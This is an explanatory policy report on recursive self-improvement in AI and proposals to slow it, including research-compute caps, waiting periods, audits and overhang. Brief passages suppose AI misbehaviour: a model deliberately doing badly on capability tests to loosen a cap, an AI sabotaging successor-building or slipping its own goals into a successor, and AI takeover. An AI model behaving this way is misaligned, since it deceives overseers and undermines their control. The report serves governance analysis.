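# Limits on recursive self-improvement in AI: research caps, information controls and property rights

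## What is recursive self-improvement, and what could a limit act on?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then build still more capable ones. The largest AI companies already give part of their research work to their own models, and proposals to slow or limit the process multiplied in 2026. Some would cap the computing power ("compute") that a company may spend on research, or make the company wait before using a new model to help build the next. Others would set a ceiling on capability, ban particular lines of research, restrict the spread of methods and trained models, or change who owns them. These proposals act on different parts of the process, so their effects depend on how the process works.

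### Good's argument and the terms that grew out of it

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

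Good's argument leaves out things that matter to anyone who wants to limit the process. Its conclusion requires the process to repeat, with each machine designing a better one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes this step as implicit in Good's text. Good also didn't say how long each round takes or whether each improvement is harder to find than the one before. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, progress slows down instead of accelerating.

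Current writers separate several ideas that Good treated as one. AI R&D automation means using AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI research and engineering. RSI occurs when those systems do the work that produces their more capable successors, generation after generation. An intelligence explosion is a period in which that loop advances AI far faster than human researchers could. RSI can happen without an explosion, since the loop might only raise the pace of progress by some multiple, or the gains might run out early.

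The meaning of "RSI" varies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that the term often means full automation, with no human intervention needed. Ord applies it much more widely, even to cases where humans still do almost all of the work. The wide sense is more useful for discussing limits, because most of the proposed limits would start to have an effect while people are still involved. "Full RSI" then refers to the loop with no human involvement.

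Ord gives several reasons why RSI might be dangerous enough to restrict. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or society's ability to respond. An AI with bad goals that helped build its successors could corrupt all of them. Larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A lead of a few months over a rival would become a much larger gap in capability, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

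### From AI-written code to a loop with no people in it

At one end of the spectrum, an AI writes code that an engineer has asked for and will check. Further along, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) run whole experiments that people have chosen, and repair the research software when it breaks. Beyond that, agents propose and test their own ideas, and people decide which results to pursue. AISI places current practice around this point, with AI systems working this way in some projects while people still set the priorities. At the other end, AI systems choose the questions, do the work, judge the results and train the next model without human intervention.

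A law that restricts "recursive self-improvement" has to draw a line somewhere along this range. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit, started an initiative on the problem, and in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson (2026) examines how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which set-ups call for stronger safeguards. IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page reports broad agreement that systems capable of RSI need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like.

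There is no consensus on where to draw the line because the obvious tests are flawed. If a rule applied only once the last human left the loop, a company could evade it by keeping an engineer who approves a thousand changes a day without reading them. The share of code that AI writes is simple to count, but it is weak evidence of who decides what the code is for. Whether the loop is closed is also a poor guide to danger. An AI agent that rewrites its own instructions after each failed task, with no human involved, is a closed loop, but it is also an ordinary commercial product whose gains soon level off. A company where several hundred people direct a very large number of AI researchers has an open loop and may be progressing much faster.

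### The inputs to AI progress

The alternative to regulating the loop itself is to regulate its inputs: human researchers, AI researchers, compute and ideas. Human researchers supply some of the labour and, so far, most of the judgement. AI researchers supply a growing share of the rest. Companies use compute to train models, to run the experiments that test ideas, and to run the AI researchers themselves. Ideas are the accumulated knowledge of methods that get more capability out of the same compute. Unlike the other inputs, they aren't used up when another company uses them.

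| Limit | Input it acts on | How it would slow the loop |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute cap | Compute, and the AI labour that runs on it | The company runs fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers at once |
| Waiting period | AI research labour | The newest model stays out of research for a set time, so older models do the work |
| Capability ceiling | AI research labour | No model passes a measured level until the developer meets stated conditions |
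| Research ban | Ideas | Researchers stop looking for a particular kind of method |
| Information control | Ideas | Methods and trained models stay where they are, and rivals must find their own |
| Change in property rights | Ideas, and the money that pays for all the inputs | A company earns more or less from a discovery, and adjusts its spending on the next one |

### A growth model

Whether a limit on an input merely delays an intelligence explosion or prevents one depends on how the inputs combine. Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces growth, and that several writers have since carried over to AI. Let S be the software level, meaning the amount of useful AI work that a developer's methods get out of one unit of compute. Let R be research effort. Then

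dS/dt = k·R^λ·S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and k is a constant for research productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplication and poor coordination among people working at the same time. With λ = 0.8, twice as many researchers make only 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as much progress. The exponent β (beta) is greater than 0 and accounts for easy ideas running out.

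Suppose humans do all the research and their number stays fixed. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, k·R^λ·S^(−β), which falls as S rises. With β = 0.8, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate to 57% of what it was, so the field has to keep hiring researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

Now suppose that AI does the research. Research effort is then the amount of AI labour that the developer can run, which is its compute C multiplied by its software level, so R = C·S. Better software yields more AI researchers from the same chips. Put into the equation, this gives

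dS/dt = k·C^λ·S^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of k·C^λ·S^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, even on a fixed stock of chips. If λ is smaller than β, ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour piles up, and progress slows. The table follows five successive doublings of S under made-up values, with compute held constant and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

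| λ | β | Months for each doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 11 years |

Compute appears in the growth rate only as a multiplier. If a rule halved C in the top row, each doubling would take 1.74 times as long, so the 12 months would become 21 and the 3 months would become 5. Successive doublings would still get shorter. In this model, a cap on research compute delays progress but doesn't change the sign of λ − β, which determines whether there is a runaway or a slowdown.

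The model is crude. It measures efficiency, so it strictly describes a "labour explosion", as Ord points out, and an AI that also became more intelligent might improve faster. The model could also overestimate the speed of improvement, because it counts a larger population of AI researchers as useful in itself. If they all have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas, the extra researchers add less, and the effective value of λ is lower than it looks.

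In the top row, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Ord shows that this result comes largely from using a continuous equation, which assumes that every improvement feeds back at once. In reality, improvement happens in steps, because a developer has to train a new model and put it to work before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time. If the generation time never drops below some minimum, only finitely many steps fit before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount of capability, so capability stays finite too, however large the gains per step become.

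Growth becomes truly vertical only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist who modelled the problem in 1985. In it, AI researchers run on computers and work to make computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Generation times can also shrink too slowly. If they were 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on, their sum would grow without bound and growth would never become vertical. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

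Growth can still outrun every exponential without becoming vertical, and Ord regards such growth as the default form of an explosion once the steps are taken into account. Suppose that each generation takes six months and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within two years. A waiting period sets a minimum generation time, which rules out vertical growth but does not limit the size of each step, such as the one from 42 to 1,806.

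### How fast the loop was turning in late 2026

The most detailed outside evidence concerns Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI, spent eleven weeks there and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff examined internal performance data for released and unreleased models and records of training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

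METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published measurement behind this is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

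Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that public releases alone could be read as showing one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace, but the unreleased models make that reading hard to sustain. A regulator that watched only public releases would have seen the acceleration late.

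It is less certain how much of the speed-up comes from AI itself. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other AI developers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year, but the redactions cover its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part that bears most directly on λ and β.

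*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the headline number to estimate how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods, so if better methods alone account for a doubling of overall progress, the methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times because months of faster progress have already used up the easy ideas. Anthropic employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. The agreement is some evidence for Cotra's estimate, but squaring the number depends on an assumption about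 how labour and experiments combine, and people are not always good judges of their own productivity.

Compute for experiments may explain more of the acceleration than Cotra's calculation allows for. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points instead to *research* compute, reasoning that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the rate of progress would then take either a 3.5-fold rise in labour alone or a doubling of both labour and compute. On this accounting, AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration. A limit on research compute can slow progress more if research compute accounts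 for a larger share of the speed-up.

The result also has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy, which contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra summarises this as an observed or expected doubling of the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

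Anthropic's figures on its own automation point the same way. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models write more than 80% of the code the company merges, up from low single figures in early 2025, and that AI leads 26% of its AI R&D work. Anthropic's September post on the pace of AI development dates the 26% to August 2026 and puts the February figure at under 1%. Both percentages depend on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and humans still supervised the AI-led work. At OpenAI, the number of agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold in five months. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), an OpenAI employee describes the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which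 Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. That is a long extrapolation from a short series of self-assessed figures, and AISI is more cautious, saying there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

### The case for doubt

Experts do not agree on how far the automation can go. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a workshop on the question in July 2025, and its *When AI Builds AI* (2026) records both agreement and disagreement among the participants. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a survey of reactions to Anthropic's claims published on the education site DeepLearning.AI, quotes Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the company Mechanize, on "data and compute bottlenecks". The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw some marketing in the claims, but also a lot of sincere belief.

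Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, made an early version of the bottleneck argument in a 2014 essay, *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. His example was Intel, where tens of thousands of engineers used powerful computers to design better chips, which then ran the software that helped design the next ones. This feedback loop had enormous resources behind it, yet it produced steady doublings rather than an explosion. In terms of the growth model, ideas got harder to find about as fast as the effort grew. But Intel's chips improved only the engineers' tools, so only part of each gain returned to the loop as research effort. AI that does the engineers' work removes this limit, and Intel's record cannot establish what would happen then.

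In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) doubts that the gap is closing in some of the abilities self-improvement would require, such as choosing a good question or recognising a dead end. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from a training method that rewards a model when a computer can check that its answer is right. Models trained this way do well on benchmarks made of checkable questions, and tasks of this kind also dominate METR's published evidence. Salvaggio accepts that the gains are real but does not think they show that models are advancing in those other abilities.

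Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Every automated loop needs a signal that stands in for human judgement of what counts as better, and a signal that works for one task may be useless for another. A company's AI agents are typically copies of one model, so they may converge on the same few ideas if left to direct each other.

The best evidence for this view is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers took questions from papers that human scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet published. They gave the questions to AI agents without the papers and had those scientists grade the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment but did badly at almost everything else. In particular, they continued with approaches that had plainly failed. This is strong evidence that the agents tested were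 not ready for full RSI. It is much weaker evidence against a partly automated loop, because a company's own scientists can choose the hypotheses. The company where METR measured its doubling works this way.

Peter Salib, a law professor, raises a different objection, that an AI may not want to improve itself. The classic argument for AI risk is that any capable system with a goal will try to improve itself, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI considering whether to build a more capable successor is in much the same position as humanity is now. The successor might not share its goals, might be impossible to control, and might destroy the original. Unless the AI has solved the problem of giving a stronger system the right goals, it has good reason not to build one.

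The argument is strongest against the scenario in which an AI escapes and then improves itself in secret. It is weaker against the loop that exists, in which a company decides to build a successor and the AI does the work because people have told it to. An AI with the motives Salib describes might even need more supervision, since it would have reason to do that work badly or to slip its own goals into the successor. Salib does not offer the argument as a case against regulation. In a longer version, *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) holds that the argument should lower estimates of existential risk, but that AI that never improves itself could still do damage on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war.

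## How far would a cap on research computing slow it?

Under a cap on research compute, an AI company keeps all its chips but may use only some of them to make its models more capable. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, has worked out such a cap in some detail. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies shift compute from capability research to serving customers and to safety research. They call this "pacing", which means deliberately slowing AI progress without stopping it.

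### From a log of every job to a cap

The company first logs every job run on its chips, including who started it, the type of chip, the hours used, and the model or data involved. The log separates research, inference for customers (running models to answer their requests), inference for the company's own staff and agents, and monitoring for misuse. Each research entry also identifies the AI agent that launched the job and any further jobs it set off, so an auditor can trace a chain of automated experiments back to its start.

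AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Larsen and Dean count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, the generation of training data, training runs for stronger models, and the AI agents that help with any of these. Spare chips, chips out of service and new racks not yet in use count separately as idle compute.

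A company that owns several kinds of chip can't just add up the hours each one runs, so it converts them into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion ratio affects the research share the company reports. Suppose a company has 100 old chips and 100 new ones, each new chip does three times the work of an old one, and all the research runs on the new ones. The true research share is 75%, but if the official ratio is only two to one, the company reports 67%. For this reason, Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their ratios.

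The company then publishes its compute shares, perhaps every two weeks. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with a hypothetical company before and after it reallocates its compute.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

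Customer traffic that the company later uses for training also counts towards capabilities, which brings the totals to 66% and 20%.

Finally, an outside auditor checks the figures. In the longer web version of Dean and Larsen's proposal, each disclosure includes an estimated error rate and describes perhaps 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. Companies should also make these disclosures where false statements are punished, such as in their financial reports. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not hold up if a company had strong reasons to cheat, but they think stricter auditing could keep the error at about 6% even then. If that means 6 percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 15% might actually be using 21%.

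The audit would be useful even without a cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every limit on AI research needs such an audit, because a company can break almost any rule on chips that nobody is watching. Auditors have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports and that there are no others. The second task is much harder and may require special verification hardware.

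Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They assume that the cap takes effect on time, that companies comply, and that the compute companies move elsewhere does little for capabilities. Their group also expects very fast progress. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report the group's median dates for AI that can fully automate AI research, which all fall in 2027, the earliest in May. If underlying progress were slower, the delay would be longer, because the cap would stretch a longer interval.

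Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely fail to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any single detail. Lifland and colleagues are more guarded about the length of the delay. They write that SB 27, a California bill that would combine a compute cap with a waiting period, might "quite optimistically" gain a year or so.

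### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out an earlier variant based on minimum shares of compute. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including training. The project also suggests a customer minimum of 100%, which would amount to a pause, as a stopgap that needs little preparation.

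The customer minimum protects a company's revenue, but the company could get around it by hiring an outside firm to run its model and generate training data, then buying the data back. The outside firm's usage would count as serving customers. To close this loophole, the project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer traffic.

The safety minimum relies on publication so that auditors don't have to judge whether research is really about safety. A company that used this part of its compute for capability research would pay for all of it and give its competitors the results for free. But a company that has to publish its code may keep its best models and methods out of its safety experiments, which would then reveal less about the systems that matter. The project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, let companies withhold approved details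 such as a model's architecture, and raise the share only once the arrangement was producing useful safety work.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026) combines a hard cap on total research compute, a separate limit on single training runs, and a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. The hard limits are for dangers that could arise suddenly, and the tax is for harms that grow more gradually and that society needs time to adapt to. Under a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, incentives to move compute into inference and new applications would begin only once automated research passed a risk threshold.

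### What a tenfold cut would do

In simulations with the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts, a tenfold cut in research compute slowed progress about sixfold (80% interval: 3.5 to 8). The simulations compare two companies that start at the same level of capability, one with its research compute frozen at its current level and the other with it frozen at a tenth of that. Research compute here includes all compute used for experiments, AI research agents and final training runs, and the simulations cut all three in the same proportion.

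The slowdown is less than tenfold because of how capability accumulates. The model measures capability by the effective compute that has gone into a company's training so far, with each operation counting for more when the software is better. A cut leaves the company's existing models in place but reduces what it can add each month, so the growth rate of capability falls tenfold at first. Software research slows by less than that, and better software makes each remaining operation count for more. Capability growth therefore partly recovers, until it matches the new, slower growth of software.

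By the time the slower company reaches a given level of capability, it has used less compute and has had to find better software to make up for it. Since easy ideas run out, better software also means that the next improvement is harder to find. Let r be the factor by which the cut directly reduces research effort, and let β be the rate at which ideas get harder to find, as in the growth model. The overall slowdown N then satisfies

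N = r·(10/N)^β

The term 10/N is the extra software the slower company needs at the same capability. If the tenfold cut reduces research effort fourfold and β is 0.8, N is about 6, since 4 × (10/6)^0.8 is about 6. N would be 4 if ideas did not get harder to find, and would approach 10 if they got harder extremely quickly.

Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. The result also depends on how strongly software progress responds to experiment compute. The model's builders estimated this by polling AI researchers, which is weak evidence for such an important number. The timing of the cut matters somewhat less. If it came two years before AI fully automated coding, the median slowdown would be about fivefold.

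### A worked example for the 15% cap

The growth model gives a rough estimate for a smaller cut. Progress in that model is proportional to C^λ, where C is research compute. A λ of about 0.78 reproduces the sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut, because 10^0.78 is about 6. Cutting the capability share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3, and 4.3^0.78 is about 3.1, so progress would run at roughly a third of its former speed.

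This is an illustration, not a forecast. λ is a fitted number that combines the effects of everything in the more detailed simulation, including the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The ends of the 80% interval correspond to 2.2-fold and 3.7-fold slowdowns. If auditing error meant the true share was 21%, the slowdown would drop from 3.1-fold to 2.4-fold. It would also be smaller if the cap left research labour untouched. In Tadepalli's account of Anthropic's acceleration, compute has an exponent of only 0.45, so the same cut would slow software progress about twofold.

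The example fits the one-year estimate if the cap applies to progress that would otherwise have taken about six months. At a third of the speed, that progress would take about a year and a half, or about a year longer.

The next table applies the slowdown to five successive doublings of the software level. It uses λ = 0.78 and β = 0.3, holds total compute constant, and assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months without a cap.

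| Doubling | Months without a cap | Months with a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 37 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 27 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 19 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 14 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Total | 34 | 107 |

The cap triples every entry, but each doubling still takes about 72% as long as the one before, because a fixed cap doesn't change λ or β.

The cap adds 25 months to the first doubling and only 7 to the fifth. The AI Futures Project makes the same criticism of its own proposal, that a constant share causes most of its delay at fairly low levels of capability. But extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and stronger AI could help with safety research. This is one reason Lifland and colleagues like the combination in SB 27, where the cap slows progress immediately and the waiting period has more effect once AI does the research.

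### If compute is the only bottleneck

Progress may depend on compute even more heavily than the AI Futures Model implies. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI agents complete with 50% reliability. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while research compute also grew exponentially. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, the efficiency of the algorithms. A improves according to

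dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

where E is the compute spent on experiments. This is the growth model with experiment compute as the only research input. When E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast. Training compute and algorithms then both follow the growth of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share algorithms but differ in training compute, so their time horizons should rise with compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the test as decisive, because the line flattened somewhat at the top and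 the test covered only two families.

OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. In a forecast based on them, AI would reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The model cannot show whether a cap would prevent an intelligence explosion, because its assumptions rule out a "software-only" explosion, in which AI researchers keep improving the software on a fixed stock of chips. The model treats neither human nor AI labour as a constraint on research, so extra AI researchers add nothing. With E fixed, progress in algorithms can only slow down. If AI labour does matter, the forecasts hold only until a software-only explosion begins.

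A cap set as a percentage of a company's compute has the weakness that it cuts research compute only once. After that, research compute grows as fast as the company's total. On Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions, the growth rate of AI progress would eventually return to its old value, and the lasting effect would be a fixed delay equal to the time compute takes to grow 4.3-fold. That delay would be about two years if compute doubled every year, or about one year at the fourfold to fivefold yearly growth that the research group Epoch AI reported for pretraining compute in 2025. (Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Slowing the growth rate permanently would require a percentage that keeps falling or a limit on the absolute amount of research compute.

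### How many ideas would survive a strict cap?

Both models treat research progress as continuous, whereas *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines individual discoveries. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett estimated the total operations (FLOP) used in the original experiments and the capacity of the hardware they ran on, then counted how many innovations would have fitted under various caps.

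About half of the innovations would still have been possible under a cap on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. A cap on hardware of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. The Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways to do mathematically identical calculations. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, required hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

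Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The count could err in either direction. It includes only successful, published experiments, so it omits failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. But researchers under a cap would stop unpromising experiments earlier and look for ideas that take little compute to test. The study also omits post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions, and the unpublished methods of closed companies.

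Compute requirements have also been rising. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number used grew 2.5-fold a year, far faster than the price of compute fell. If that growth continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap near that level might slow research more.

These results do not contradict the sixfold slowdown. Barnett examines which discoveries remain possible under a cap on each researcher or developer. A company with a 15% share of a very large stock of chips could still run every experiment in the catalogue, but fewer at once. The study is stronger evidence against the hope that a cap on the largest companies would stop important ideas from appearing at all, since small groups outside the cap could still find them.

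### Telling capability research from safety research

Much research improves both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, grants that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure and agree to, but considers them "fairly easy to game". If the categories of research are vague, a company can relabel a capability project as safety work and continue it.

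Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition can track exactly which work improves capabilities. They think a cap should still slow progress substantially even if companies relabel their work, and experts should mostly agree on whether a project counts. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet those requirements. They prefer a narrower definition that leaves compute for safety work and for serving outside customers, which spreads access to the models and knowledge of what they can do. They would count doubtful cases as capability research but ignore jobs that use very little compute. If "narrow safety activities" proved too difficult to judge, they would drop that exemption.

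This is a good answer to relabelling, since the cap works as long as the exempt work is harmless. But a 15% cap would restrict some safety research, because safety projects that also help capabilities would have to compete for chips with the company's most profitable experiments. The August rule on publication avoids this but creates the problem of companies withholding their best methods.

Neither approach covers research done outside the company. Lifland and colleagues point out that under SB 27, startups could do AI research with a frontier developer's models without counting towards the developer's cap. The developer might then get the results. Larsen and Dean would have companies state explicitly in their disclosures that they are not using outside compute in this way. A company that evaded the cap would then be making a false statement, but the disclosure would not make the evasion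 easy to detect.

### Efficiency gains under a fixed cap

Better methods get more capability out of the same chips, so a fixed cap on compute becomes looser every year. The problem is worst for rules that apply only to models above a certain size, such as SB 27, whose limits cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues expect that new models below that line could outperform older and larger ones, which would let companies do their research with exempt models.

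Epoch AI and policy staff from Google DeepMind give examples of how poorly a count of training operations can reflect a model's ability. OpenAI's o1 was apparently built on GPT-4o and probably added less than 10% to its pretraining compute, but it scored 77% on a benchmark of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, can also make the count misleading. An early distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute, and regulators usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model.

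A cap on a company's whole research share avoids these gaps, because it counts the experiments, the generated data and the teacher models as well as the final training run. But the software would still improve. In the worked example, each doubling of the software level makes research faster, so a regulator would have to cut research compute by about 35% at every doubling to hold the pace steady. If total compute stayed constant, a cap that started at 15% would have to fall to 10%, then 6%, and to less than 2% after five doublings. The August proposal allows for something like this, since the government would measure the capabilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares in response. A company that wanted a looser cap would have a reason to make its models do badly on the tests.

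### Overhang

An overhang is unused compute or ideas that build up under a limit and allow a fast jump in progress when it ends. If progress resumed in a sudden burst, the limit might have made things more dangerous. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this can happen only if the limit ends suddenly or companies find a way round it, and only if progress can then catch up with where it would have been. If a limit is stable and hard to evade, it does not matter what companies could do without it.

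AI progress is unlikely to catch up fully after a cap ends, because developers learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one. Slower progress also means less revenue, less investment and less help from AI with research. Progress could quite possibly catch up in part. AI Impacts suggests planning for what follows a limit, for example by raising a ceiling gradually instead of letting it expire on a fixed date.

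Limits that only delay training runs are especially prone to creating a "software overhang", because researchers keep finding better methods during the delay. Lifland uses the term for a stock of unused improvements that a company can apply all at once or that a rival can steal. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. A cap on research compute also slows the search for better methods, so fewer unused improvements accumulate.

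A cap that works by reallocation leaves an overhang of chips, however. The company keeps buying chips to serve customers, and it could switch many of them back to research when the cap ended. In the worked example, research compute would immediately rise 4.3-fold and progress would become three times as fast, even if the company had bought no new chips during the cap. Companies might also stockpile training data while the cap was in force. The AI Futures Project considers the overhang more dangerous under a long international agreement than under a short domestic one, because more chips would accumulate. Its scenario for such an agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement meant to keep either side from using those chips for a sudden race if the agreement collapses.

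## What would a waiting period before a new model does research achieve?

A waiting period keeps a company's newest model out of research for a set time, but leaves the company free to divide its compute as it likes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as part of a law on frontier developers. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei would also give the government a separate power to block training runs.

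Amodei wants a principled way to distinguish routine uses of AI in research from full recursive self-improvement. A waiting period uses the model's age to make that distinction, so the regulator doesn't have to decide how much of the research people still do.

Anthropic is trying a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capabilities research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company can still use the model for safety and security work, and that Amodei calls its voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Amodei argues, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, that even 14 days prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next. The delay also gives human researchers more time to study the model first.

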